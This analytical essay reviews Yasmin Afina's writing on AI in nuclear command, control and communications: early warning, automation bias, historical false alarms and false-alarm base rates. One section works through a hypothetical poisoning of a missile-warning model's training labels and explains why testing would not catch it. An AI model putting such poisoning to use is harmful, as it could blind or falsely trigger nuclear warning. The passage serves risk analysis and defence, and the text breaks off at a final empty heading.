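# Yasmin Afina on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

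## Nuclear command systems, and where Afina's work on them is found

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and get the order to its nuclear forces. Computers have done part of this work since the Cold War, and some of their programs count as artificial intelligence in an older, broad sense of the term. The present dispute is about which parts of the system newer kinds of AI could improve, and what errors they could introduce when there are only minutes to correct them.

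Yasmin Afina, a researcher trained in international law, began studying these questions at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, and now works at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Her analysis is spread across four texts from 2020 to 2023. Two of them have several authors, and none is solely about AI in nuclear command.

### One warning, step by step

More is publicly known about the American system than about any other. In *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems*, Afina, Inverarity and Unal (2020) describe it as a collection of as many as 160 systems, much of it left over from the Cold War and now being modernised. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, the former Pentagon official John Harvey says it has four jobs: give clear and timely warning of an attack, bring the president and senior advisers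 into a conference, send the president's authenticated decision to the forces, and keep control of the surviving forces.

A missile launched from a silo in Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast would take perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. If the president wants the option of retaliating before the missile lands, everything from detection to launch has to happen within that time.

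Satellites detect the launch first, using infrared sensors that pick up the rocket's heat. The newer ones, which form the Space Based Infrared System, can scan a wide area and focus on one spot at the same time. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom provide a second, independent kind of evidence. Afina and colleagues point out that the radars are still vulnerable to attack despite this overlap, because they stand at three fixed sites.

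Missile-warning systems already use rule-based AI to identify a launch and work out its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In a rule-based program, engineers write the conditions, for example that a heat source above a certain level, moving along a certain kind of path, counts as a missile. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why.

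In machine learning, by contrast, developers give a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. It can pick up patterns that no engineer thought to write down, which makes it attractive for finding a faint signal in noisy data. But its developers may be unable to say why it took a particular flash for a missile, and people in the field call such a system a black box. A learned program can also be brittle, meaning it fails when conditions differ from those in its examples. Security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, as Mishra and Reiner note, and that preference favours hand-written rules.

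After sensors detect a possible launch, officers have to judge whether it is real, how large the attack is and where it is going. This used to be harder, partly because each sensor's data stayed in its own system. At NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, a program called Pathfinder now combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, and according to Mishra and Reiner it lets operators assess threats faster. AI could also flag readings that fit no known pattern, or compare the sensor data with intelligence reports. Early warning covers this whole process, from the first infrared reading to the officers' judgment.

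The officers' behaviour matters as much as the software's. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a one-day workshop of 30 officials, academics and policy specialists, cites a considerable literature on people who follow a machine's directions despite obvious reasons not to. The participants added that officers who rely on a program for years may lose the skill to manage without it. Having an officer validate warnings is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears if the officer nearly always agrees with the program.

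The same workshop placed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI. That label is defensible for the rule-based software the participants had in mind, which merges streams of data. It is a poor description of a machine-learning program that judges whether an attack is real, because every later step depends on that judgement.

The 2024 edition of the *Defense Primer* explains that if the warning is judged credible, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and other senior advisers. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. According to a U.S. Department of Defense handbook, a president in a crisis hears how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve the national or military aim, and what the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal consequences would be.

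Decision support software helps with this part while a person decides. It might sort incoming reports by importance, model the consequences of each option or suggest other options. Much of the work would happen long before any crisis, since military planners prepare the president's options in advance, using data on both sides' forces, geography and likely threats. The workshop's participants rated AI as riskier in planning, targeting and decision support than in maintenance or communications, and they singled out programs that predict an adversary's behaviour.

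The Institute for Security and Technology likewise treats warning and decision support as separate subsystems in *Separating the hype from reality*, with good reason. Whether a missile has left its silo is a question of fact that a second sensor can help to settle. But there is little or no past data for checking a program's estimate of what the other government intends or how it would respond to a limited strike, and a confident estimate can look just like a well-founded one.

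The decision to launch is a further step, which in the United States belongs to the president alone. Advisers may counsel the president, but Afina and colleagues stress that none of them can veto the order. In principle, a program could issue the order itself once the sensors reported an attack. The NC3 chapter of the same paper recorded in 2020 that AI and machine learning played no part in the launch decision, although armed forces were slowly bringing them into other parts of their decision-making.

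Human control requires that people have the authority, information and time to make the decision themselves, so keeping a program out of that last step is not enough to secure it. A president who has full legal authority but only eight minutes to decide, and who sees only what software has selected, has less control than the constitution implies. Specialists have not settled how much control is enough, and the Federation of American Scientists reports little understanding of what the common phrase "meaningful human control" includes.

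Once the president has decided, staff send the order as an emergency action message, in a form that crews can authenticate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the message has to reach bombers in the air, submarines under water and missiles in silos across the Midwest. No single radio band serves them all. Satellites carry messages to aircrews and missile crews at very high frequencies, which resist jamming and are less affected than others by the radio blackout that a nuclear explosion causes. These frequencies do not penetrate deep water, so submerged submarines listen for very low frequency signals from large antennas on land. According to another Congressional Research Service briefing, some of the satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Specialists call this sharing entanglement. It means that an attack on a shared link in a conventional war could look like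 an attack on the nuclear system.

AI's role in communications would be mostly protective. It could verify a sender's identity, check that a signal is authentic or detect an intruder in the network. The workshop's participants also imagined that AI might one day let forces operate where communications have failed altogether. That use differs from the others because it would start to replace the president's order instead of protecting it.

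In the last step, crews report back to commanders on what they have done and what condition they are in. Commanders keep control of the surviving forces, perhaps for a long time and with much of the network gone. In peacetime, commanders use the same channels to check which missiles, aircraft and links are working. Machine learning can search maintenance records for the patterns that come before a breakdown. Workshop participants broadly agreed that this carries little risk and could make the weapons safer.

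It concluded that, in general, AI helps most where stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data is plentiful and people can check the output, and is most dangerous where these conditions are missing. Maintenance meets all of these conditions, while a launch decision meets none of them, since the stakes are extremely high, nobody has real data on a nuclear exchange, and there may be no time to check the output.

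### Afina's posts and the four texts

Afina studied law at Essex, Toulouse and Geneva, and worked for UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs before joining Chatham House in April 2019, according to the University of Essex. The 2020 NATO paper lists her as a research assistant working on nuclear weapons systems, cyber operations, AI and international law. She was a research analyst by March 2022 and a research associate a year later. According to UNIDIR, she also led Chatham House's work on AI policy as a research fellow. She is now a researcher in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies lists her as an expert for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). Her doctorate, from Essex, dealt with the law of armed conflict and AI for military targeting. Her interest in whether a system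 is reliable enough to be lawful, a question that also applies outside nuclear weapons, reflects that background.

All four texts are based on public material, past incidents and expert opinion. None draws on access to classified systems or reports an experiment that Afina or her co-authors ran on an AI system. Their claims about AI in nuclear command are therefore inferences from how such software behaves elsewhere and how command systems and the people in them have failed before.

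The earliest is the NATO paper of July 2020, which Afina wrote as first author with Calum Inverarity and Beyza Unal, both then also at Chatham House. It covers the cybersecurity of NATO's conventional and nuclear command systems, with AI as one technology among several. Afina and colleagues acknowledge that most of the open information dates from the Cold War, that some of it lacks official confirmation, and that the experts who interpret it, including former officials, may be biased or may censor themselves. They tried to compensate by holding discussions with experts and officials under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They also used published US government audits and reported accidents and intrusions. The incidents in the NC3 chapter involve ordinary software, hardware and networks, so they are good evidence that military systems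 have weaknesses but only indirect evidence about machine learning.

Afina alone wrote *Rage Against the Algorithm* (Afina, 2020), a short comment that Chatham House published on 27 August 2020. It discusses military AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. Its evidence comes from other people's tests, chiefly a simulated air battle between an algorithm and a US Air Force pilot, and a Google program for screening eye disease. The comment is the clearest record of her own view of the technology at that date, but any application to nuclear command is the reader's inference.

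The March 2022 paper, by contrast, is entirely about nuclear weapons, and Afina's part in it is hard to isolate. The title page of *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) credits Beyza Unal "with" Julia Cournoyer, Inverarity and Afina, in that order. Unal is plainly the lead author, and no single sentence can safely be attributed to Afina. The paper is mainly about human judgement, and AI is a minor topic. It examines three cases: a Soviet false alarm and a NATO exercise, both in 1983, and a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. The team consulted eight named specialists on nuclear history and policy, among them Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces. They also held a research meeting with contributions from Christopher Ford and the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, and talked to a neurosurgeon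 about how the brain works. Such case studies can show how officers reasoned under pressure, but not how they would have treated the output of a machine-learning program, because none of them had one.

On 30 March 2023 Afina gave evidence in person to the UK House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records her answers beside those of Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and Charles Ovink, of the UN disarmament office. The inquiry covered AI in weapons systems generally, so a remark in the transcript applies to nuclear command only where the speaker says so. Afina's answers are in her own words, as is the 2020 comment, though she sometimes begins by endorsing what Ovink has just said. The chair skipped opening statements, and the answers are expert opinion given on the spot, without the references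 a written paper would include.

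## 2020: corrupted data, cyberattack and the limits of testing

The July 2020 paper on NATO covers AI only in one paragraph of the main chapter, a remark about automated cyber defence and part of the conclusion. According to the paragraph in the main chapter, an enemy could corrupt a command system by corrupting the data used to train its machine-learning software.

### Five areas of protection

Afina and colleagues divide the defence of command systems into five areas. The list is based on their own reading of NATO documents and is not NATO policy. The first area is software and networks, including the links between command posts and weapons. In 2009 the Conficker virus spread through the French navy's internal network because staff had not installed Microsoft updates. The second is data, which needs protection from theft and tampering. Hardware covers sensors, cables and computers, which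 an enemy can jam, cut or disable with bursts of microwaves.

The fourth area is control over who gets access to buildings, networks and files. The authors rely on two 2018 audits in which the Pentagon's Inspector General found weak passwords at missile-defence contractors and a flaw that officials had known about since 1990 and never fixed. The last area is security by design, or building in protection from the start and maintaining it throughout a weapon's life. The areas overlap. In 2011, for example, malware recorded every keystroke of the crews flying American Predator and Reaper drones, so a software breach also exposed data on how the crews worked.

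Afina and colleagues discuss AI as part of their treatment of data because machine learning depends heavily on the quantity and quality of the data it uses. They expect that automation could help every part of command and control by gathering and processing more data. They list training and simulation, data analysis, situational awareness (knowing what is happening and where), decision-making, control and monitoring, but do not sort these uses by risk or separate nuclear from conventional ones. They state that AI was not then part of launch decisions, so the danger they describe lay mainly in what leaders would be told before deciding.

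### Poisoned data and a missile warning

The 2020 paper has a single sentence on data poisoning itself: an attack on the pool of data would corrupt the learning model, and then the results commanders rely on. It cites a 2017 conference paper by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues on defences against such attacks, but no military case.

Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM*, reports that American infrared satellites detect about 8,000 events a year, of which ground controllers can attribute only 200 to missile launches. Suppose engineers want to train an early-warning program to pick out the launches. They collect ten years of records, containing 80,000 events, including 2,000 launches, and an analyst labels each event. The program learns to match the labels, including any that are false.

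Now an attacker gets into the archive, perhaps through a contractor that stores it, and relabels 20 launches as fires on the ground. These launches all share some feature, such as an unusual pattern of heat in the first seconds, so the program learns that this pattern means there is no missile.

Engineers would normally test the program before using it. If they tested it on all 80,000 events with correct labels, getting those 20 wrong would lower its score by 0.025 percentage points, which nobody would notice. If the test records came from the same archive, with the same false labels, the score would not fall at all. The program would work well in service until a missile with that heat pattern left its silo, and then it would report a fire. An attacker who wanted a false alarm would instead add records that label a harmless flash as a launch.

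Ground radars could still contradict the satellites, although they detect a missile later in its flight. That protection shrinks if one program merges both kinds of data, because officers then receive a single judgement that already contains the error. The error might also look convincing. On 3 June 1980, a screen at a US Strategic Air Command post showed Soviet missiles on their way, and bomber pilots were ordered to start their engines. Borja recounts that people realised something was wrong because the number of missiles changed erratically, with no clear pattern of attack. A program trained on corrupted launch data could produce a steady, believable number.

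An attacker could also feed false readings into a warning system while it is running, whether the system uses machine learning or hand-written rules. But machine learning also lets the attacker corrupt the system earlier, even years before a crisis. A scan for malicious code would find none, because the damage is spread through numerical parameters that engineers cannot interpret.

Borja gives some reason to think that attackers could get in through suppliers. The Pentagon's Inspector General found in 2018 that the infrared satellite programme had not followed some procedures for securing its supply chain. According to documents released in 2016, the programme's testers had never completed a penetration test, in which friendly hackers try to break in. Neither finding is evidence that anyone has poisoned warning data, or that the United States has trained a program of this kind on it.

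### Two failures without an attacker

Afina and colleagues cite accidents as evidence that command systems do fail. No official attributed either of the two most relevant accidents to a cyberattack, and neither involved AI.

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the US total. The outage lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to the Pentagon's account, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). The five underground control centres take turns to communicate with the missiles, and a fault in one of them jammed the channel for all five. Crews used security cameras at the silos to confirm that the missiles were still there.

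Afina and colleagues repeat reports that heat and vibration had dislodged a circuit card. According to Burns (2013), in *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force*, investigators found instead that a replacement card sat an eighth of an inch short of its proper position. The same thing had happened in 1998, and the Air Force had not carried out all the recommendations from that inquiry, which included laying a straightedge across the cards after replacing any.

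The Air Force maintained that it never lost the ability to launch during the outage, The Independent reported. *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), the opinion article reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat, states that the crews could not have fired the missiles. Borja's account explains how both could be true. The underground crews had lost their connection, but the missiles could still take a launch order by radio from an aircraft. The ground centres normally send a constant signal that blocks such orders. They could not send it during the outage, so they could not have stopped anyone able to imitate the aircraft's command. The misplaced card had therefore removed a safeguard against unauthorised launch, which is more worrying than blank screens.

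President Obama then ordered a search for similar weaknesses. The findings remain classified, but officials told the reprinted article's author that hackers could have used internet connections at the silos to shut down the missiles' guidance. Afina and colleagues draw a narrower lesson from the outage. In a tense period, officers who do not know why their screens have gone blank may suspect an attack, so states need procedures for quickly identifying the kind of failure.

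The second case is weaker evidence. In June 2016 the British submarine HMS Vengeance fired an unarmed Trident missile off Florida, and the missile reportedly went several thousand miles off course. Afina and colleagues, relying on newspaper reports, trace the problem to telemetry, the measurements that sensors collect and relay during a flight. They use it to argue that an enemy who tampered with sensors could do serious harm. But the British government has never disclosed the cause, as CBS News noted when a later Trident test also failed. The argument is reasonable without this example, which adds little support.

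### Shared systems and the choice to escalate

American early-warning satellites also alert defences against conventional missiles, so an enemy in a conventional war has a reason to attack the satellites. Afina and colleagues take their account of this entanglement from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, who described two routes to escalation.

Acton calls one of them "misinterpreted warning". In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, a 2018 Belfer Center policy brief, Acton imagines American defences shooting down Russia's conventional missiles over Europe. Russia then attacks the US warning system so that more of its missiles get through. Washington concludes that Russia is clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike on the United States.

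The other route concerns what Acton calls the damage-limitation window. If a nuclear war began, the United States would try to destroy enemy missiles before launch and intercept the rest. To do this, it needs satellites that can find mobile launchers and guide its defences. If China started to disable those satellites during a conventional war, the United States might act early for fear of losing its chance to limit the damage from a later nuclear attack, even if it expected no immediate one.

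Afina and colleagues connect this second route with "use it or lose it" pressure. The phrase fits better with crisis instability, a third route in Acton's brief that they do not name. In crisis instability, a state fears for its own nuclear forces, as China or Russia might if American strikes hit their radars. In the damage-limitation case, the United States would lose its means of attacking the other side's weapons, but its own weapons would remain safe.

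They reply to Acton that both routes assume a state already forced into an escalatory posture. "Escalation is a choice", they write, and a theory that treats it as a mechanism leaves out the people who could decide against it. They add that a state's survival may not always depend on the survival of its nuclear forces.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Acton himself rates nuclear threats or further conventional strikes as more likely responses than nuclear use in his brief. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, also calls greater awareness among officials the simplest way to reduce the danger, advice that would be pointless if escalation were automatic. Still, leaders act on what they believe is happening, and an attack on a warning system makes it harder for them to find out. Cyber operations make this worse because, as Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) point out in *Reducing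 the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, a government could mistakenly think that code written only for spying was meant to destroy. Poisoned data would raise the same doubt, since a government that found false records in the archive behind a shared satellite could not easily tell whether the attacker wanted to blind its conventional defences or its nuclear warning.

### How hard such attacks are, and what NATO should do

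Afina and colleagues acknowledge that some experts doubt whether anyone could carry out a serious cyberattack on nuclear command. An attacker would have to map a secret system, work out how its parts depend on each other, find a way in, disable the backups, and then build and test malware specific to that system. If the operators changed a configuration, the attacker would have to redo part of this work. Few states have the skill to do all this. Even if an infected USB stick reached the right computer, the attack may still fail if other barriers hold.

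Data poisoning would avoid some of these difficulties, since the archive may be held by a supplier, outside the most protected networks. But the attacker has to know which records the engineers will use, and cannot check whether the poisoning has worked.

The authors want to avoid two errors, which they call "false confidence" and "false stress". Officials who trust their systems too much may use nuclear weapons by accident, while excessive fear distorts policy and wastes money. The authors suspect that campaigners and outside analysts sometimes exaggerate the problem and that governments understate it, and they admit that the public cannot know how many reported attacks endangered a nuclear system. They accept that some technical weakness can be useful over time, because operators learn from small incidents, but they see almost no margin for error for the people who decide on nuclear use.

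They therefore recommend that governments publish what they safely can and that experts challenge false certainties in either direction. Rules such as a ban on smart watches in military compounds are not enough, so NATO members should also design systems that are easier for people to use safely. NATO should study how its adversaries think about command and control, deal with the risks of buying Russian or Chinese equipment, and examine the Soviet-era equipment that members such as Poland and Romania still own. Because it cannot defend everything, it should decide which assets can tolerate no risk and prioritise those. Elsewhere, the paper argues that NATO cannot accept a high level of cyber risk in nuclear command.

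None of this is specific to AI. They propose no limit on machine learning in early warning and no rule that a person must take the launch decision. Their conclusion is partly hopeful about AI. They predict that automated tools will play a growing part in finding and repairing weaknesses, and they cite DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It had paid the company Galois to build a tool that combines human and machine effort to find flaws that older methods miss. They also suggest that modelling and the analysis of large data sets could give leaders useful information when time is very short.

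The case for repair tools is stronger than the case for decision aids, because an engineer can check a reported flaw in peacetime and a false report takes up some hours of work. The suggestion about decisions is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The authors offer new technology as a help to leaders who doubt their data, but a program trained on the same data would reproduce its errors. A program could help only if its data came from another source and people had checked that data separately.

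### A dogfight, an eye clinic and nuclear warning

A month later, in *Rage Against the Algorithm*, Afina turned to a different worry, that software can fail even when nobody attacks it. She was responding to DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which an algorithm flying a simulated F-16 beat an Air Force pilot 5–0. The agency's deputy director declared such tools ready for weapons designers to use, but Afina disagreed. She was writing about combat aircraft, and some of her points apply to nuclear command better than others.

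Her main objection was that the contest left out the difficulties of real combat, such as bad weather, poor visibility and opponents who do unexpected things. The algorithm had complete information about its surroundings and had trained repeatedly on the rules and limits of that one environment. She also gave a medical example of software already used outside the laboratory. Google Health built a program to screen eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. It was more than 90 per cent accurate in the lab, where it had learned from high-quality scans. In use, it rejected more than a fifth of scans as too poor to read, and screening took at least as much time and money as before.

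This is a mild form of brittleness, because the program gave no answer. If a warning program left a fifth of 8,000 infrared events a year unclassified, officers would have to judge 1,600 themselves, or between four and five a day. That would be a nuisance, but a program that classified unfamiliar events anyway, with high confidence, would be far more dangerous.

The point about testing applies more strongly to nuclear warning than to air combat. Air forces can fly a new system against real pilots in real weather. Warning programs can be trained on a couple of hundred real launches a year, which may be enough for them to recognise a rocket. But none of those launches was a nuclear attack, so developers would have to invent examples to train a program for its most important task, judging whether an attack is under way and on what scale. The program would then reflect its designers' assumptions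 about how an enemy would behave, which a real enemy would have strong reasons to defy.

Afina writes that developers would need to program every eventuality in line with the commander's intent. This wording is loose because it describes hand-written rules. With machine learning, the danger lies in eventualities missing from the training examples.

She notes that an aircraft without a pilot can turn harder than a human body could stand, but that the strain may damage its sensors and give the algorithm bad data. Warning satellites and radars do not make such turns, so this risk does not extend to them. She also notes that an enemy can use electronic interference against the equipment an algorithm depends on, which is a direct concern for warning systems too.

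She thought legal compliance was perhaps the greatest consideration. Under the law of armed conflict, a system that attacks has to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions, including calling off an attack. The dogfight tested none of this. A program that only detects launches makes no such judgements, so the objection hardly applies to it. It does apply to decision-support software that proposes or ranks nuclear strikes, where the stakes are higher than in air combat because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

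Afina also wanted developers to deal with the black box problem so that they could improve the algorithm over time and investigators could establish what went wrong after an incident or a suspected breach of the law. The Minuteman outage shows why investigators need this. They traced that failure to one card and could propose a remedy that cost almost nothing. If a machine-learning program had caused it, they might have known only that certain inputs had produced a wrong output. In nuclear command, though, an explanation after the event may come too late. The officers assessing a warning would need to know within minutes why the program had classified it as an attack, which is a harder demand than the one Afina made for aircraft.

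Afina proposed holding developers accountable for reliability, covering accuracy, hardware and law, and building these requirements in from the first design through testing. Developers can use trials to check whether a fighter aircraft meets such requirements, but nuclear warning software could meet every standard anyone knows how to set and its developers would still not know how it would perform in a real attack.

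## 2022 and 2023: human judgement, speed and overconfidence in AI

If nobody can test a warning system against a real attack, much depends on the officers who read its output. The case studies in the March 2022 paper, which Unal led and Afina contributed to, show how officers and leaders have handled misleading signs of an attack.

### Complicated and complex systems

Unal and colleagues distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system may have many parts, but it behaves in regular ways. Engineers can list what might go wrong, even if they cannot say how likely each fault is. They can also trace an effect back to its cause, and standard procedures work well. In a complex system, the parts affect each other so that a small change can have a large effect, and nobody can predict how the whole will behave by studying each part separately. Some of its failures are "unknown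 unknowns", which people understand only afterwards.

The paper also draws on a related point from the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, that the way components interact can cause an accident even when none of them has broken. The misplaced circuit card in Wyoming was mostly a complicated-system fault, since investigators found the part and could say how to seat it properly. A warning network of satellites, radars, software, officers and rival governments is complex. The line between complicated and complex can move, because engineers can guard against a surprising failure once they understand it, but the faults already seen never include every possible one.

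### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Soviet early-warning satellites. His console showed one missile approaching from the United States, then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Procedure required Petrov to inform warning headquarters, which would inform the general staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Experts estimate that there were eight to 15 minutes for any checks.

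Petrov checked the readings from other satellites, and they matched. Bad weather ruled out visual confirmation, and he had no confirmation from radar. But he doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, or launch them all from one base. The top reliability rating also looked wrong to him, because the system was not supposed to reach it in those conditions. He knew the equipment well, having spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he knew the satellites had a poor record. He also had a strong gut feeling. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds at 50/50. Later assessments attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

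Most of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. Nobody kept a log that night, and his superiors reprimanded him for the omission. Historians disagree about whether the computer had alerted the general staff before he decided. Unal and colleagues write that the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war, which is more than this evidence supports. They themselves write that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch under attack, which required more evidence than a first warning. Petrov stopped the crisis early, but he was probably not the last safeguard against nuclear war.

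Unal and colleagues credit Petrov's decision partly to intuition, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as fast, automatic thinking. Yet Petrov could explain most of his reasons, and the small number of missiles was among the most important. That reason depended on an assumption about American plans, and if the United States had launched a small first strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. Unal and colleagues accept that programmers could write a rule about the number of missiles into warning software, but they doubt that programmers could foresee every case that would need such a rule.

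### When people misread the evidence

Three and a half weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet officers had better evidence than he did and still made a fatal mistake. A Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace because of an autopilot error and crossed the path of an American reconnaissance plane that the Soviets were tracking. Their radar lost the military plane and picked up the airliner. A fighter pilot followed it and reported flashing lights, but nobody on the ground treated this as a reason to stop. The pilot shot down the airliner on their orders, killing all 269 people on board.

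Unal and colleagues describe confirmation bias as a common error in which people read new evidence as support for what they already believe. For example, from 1981 Soviet intelligence searched for signs of a Western surprise attack, and its agents even watched whether British blood banks were buying more blood. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces went on higher alert. How seriously Soviet leaders took the threat is still disputed.

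Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the American intelligence officer who advised against a matching alert, later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known the full scale of the Soviet response. American warning systems had raised no alarm about it. His good decision therefore depended partly on his not having this information, which makes it a poor model for training other officers.

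In the third case, the equipment worked but its operators lacked context. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled an American Trident missile. Norway had notified Russia the month before, but the notice had not reached the radar operators. According to several accounts, President Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase within minutes, but experts who spoke to Unal and colleagues suggested that officials staged this the next day. A phone call to the radar station about the launch would have helped much more than better software.

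The paper also discusses "noise", meaning that experts given the same facts reach different conclusions. Petrov was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill, and the colleague might have reported an attack. It suggests checklists and standard procedures to reduce noise, yet it praises Petrov for departing from procedure. A checklist could still help if it required every officer to look for independent evidence without dictating the conclusion.

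They also want people with scientific training to help assess warnings, and duty officers to be trained in critical thinking and in recognising their own biases. Officers would rehearse crises mentally, as surgeons rehearse operations. This seems sensible, but they rely on the analogy with surgery and offer no trial showing that such training improves decisions about nuclear warnings.

Unal and colleagues expect nuclear command to become more automated despite criticism. They want people to oversee AI and understand its limits, including its brittleness. They are more enthusiastic about modelling. Researchers already model complex systems in climate and health policy, and they think similar methods could reveal other ways of handling a nuclear crisis. Climate scientists can check their models against long records of measurements, but nuclear crises are few and, as Unal and colleagues stress,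 each is unique. A model could show how a small incident might spread, but it could hardly show how likely a particular leader is to launch.

AI's supporters can cite these human failures as a reason to use it. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, suggests that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in nuclear decisions. He adds that machine learning's own limitations could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning" if nobody deals with them.

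### Why most alarms would be false

A calculation shows how hard it is to act on a warning of something very rare. The figures are invented, and the calculation does not come from Afina or her co-authors. Suppose a program screens 10,000 harmless events a year, such as fires and reflections, and mistakes 0.1 per cent of them for an attack. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks, which occur once a century.

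The program then produces 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alarms a year. It produces 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 true alarms a year. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

0.0099 ÷ (10 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. A program that correctly dismisses 99.9 per cent of harmless events would still be wrong nearly every time it reported an attack.

A second sensor greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it has the same error rates and officers act only when both sensors report an attack. Both would wrongly report the same harmless event as an attack 0.01 times a year (10,000 × 0.001 × 0.001), or once a century. But the pair would also miss more real attacks than a single sensor would, because either sensor can fail to detect an attack.

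| Sensors that must agree | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 a year | About 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Two, independent | 1 a century | About 1 in 2 | 2% |
| Three, independent | 1 in 100,000 years | 99.9% | 3% |
| Two, with some shared errors | 1 a year | About 1 in 100 | 2% |

In the last row, a tenth of the harmless events that cause false alarms in the first sensor also cause them in the second, which removes most of the benefit. When Petrov checked the other satellites, he learned little from their agreement, because sunlight could mislead more than one satellite of the same kind. Radar would have given him a different kind of evidence.

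The chance of attack also varies with events. In a bad week, officers might put it at 1 per cent. The program would produce about 0.19 false alarms in an average week, so an alarm in that bad week would have about a one in 20 chance of being real. Leaders would be right to take it more seriously than an alarm with a one in 1,000 chance, but it would still very probably be false.

Automation bias matters because the officer is supposed to be one of the independent checks. Suppose there are ten false alarms a year, and an officer who examines the evidence properly catches 99 of every 100. Only one would get through every ten years. If the same officer simply accepted the program's verdict half the time, about five would get through every year. Officers can also err the other way and start dismissing every alarm after hundreds of false ones. Even if only one alarm in 1,000 were real, dismissing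 that one would be a disaster.

The Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, argues that another officer in Petrov's place might well have trusted the system, and that an officer today might be less willing to question it. The first claim is plausible, but nobody can check it. Air defence provides better evidence. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington raises the same concern about human control of the final launch decision.

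Unal and colleagues quote the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair, who believed that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final. This is the closest they come to the term automation bias, which they do not use.

### Afina's evidence to the House of Lords

When Afina appeared before the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 30 March 2023, she asked its members to look beyond autonomous weapons and consider software that supports strategic decisions or helps to select targets. Such software would include much of the AI proposed for nuclear command.

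Afina listed four benefits, if the software works as intended. It could improve situational awareness by combining live battlefield data with historical records, improve intelligence collection, and model conflicts for wargames, training and planning. The main advantage, she thought, was speed in decisions where time is short, "especially in the nuclear realm". She immediately referred the committee to the risks that Charles Ovink, the UN witness, had just described. One was that faster analysis might shorten the time for decisions and increase misunderstanding between nuclear-armed states.

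If software cut the assessment of a warning from four minutes to one, a president could use the three minutes saved to wait for radar data, but advisers could also use the faster assessment to press for an earlier decision. The benefit Afina described depends on procedures that protect the time saved, and she did not propose any.

Her first group of risks was hype and misleading assumptions, starting with the word "intelligence", which attributes a human trait to software. The second was that competition distorts how people judge risk. She thought companies such as Google and Microsoft were releasing AI before they had tested it enough. The third was that armed forces would have to connect AI to existing command, control and communications systems, and that users might lack the technical knowledge to use it well. The last group covered technical reliability, including biased algorithms, poor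 training data and the black box problem.

The third group is the most relevant to nuclear command, although she was speaking about military systems generally. A new program could work well alone but badly in combination with many older systems. Unal and colleagues associate this danger with complex systems.

Later in the session, Afina described a US National Security Agency program that searched mobile phone data for people who travelled like al-Qaeda couriers and picked out an Al Jazeera journalist. She used the example to argue that the law of armed conflict should apply to such software even though it is not itself a weapon. The example also fits the false-alarm calculation, because couriers are so rare among phone users that even a small error rate will produce many innocent suspects.

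### The argument over "slow AI"

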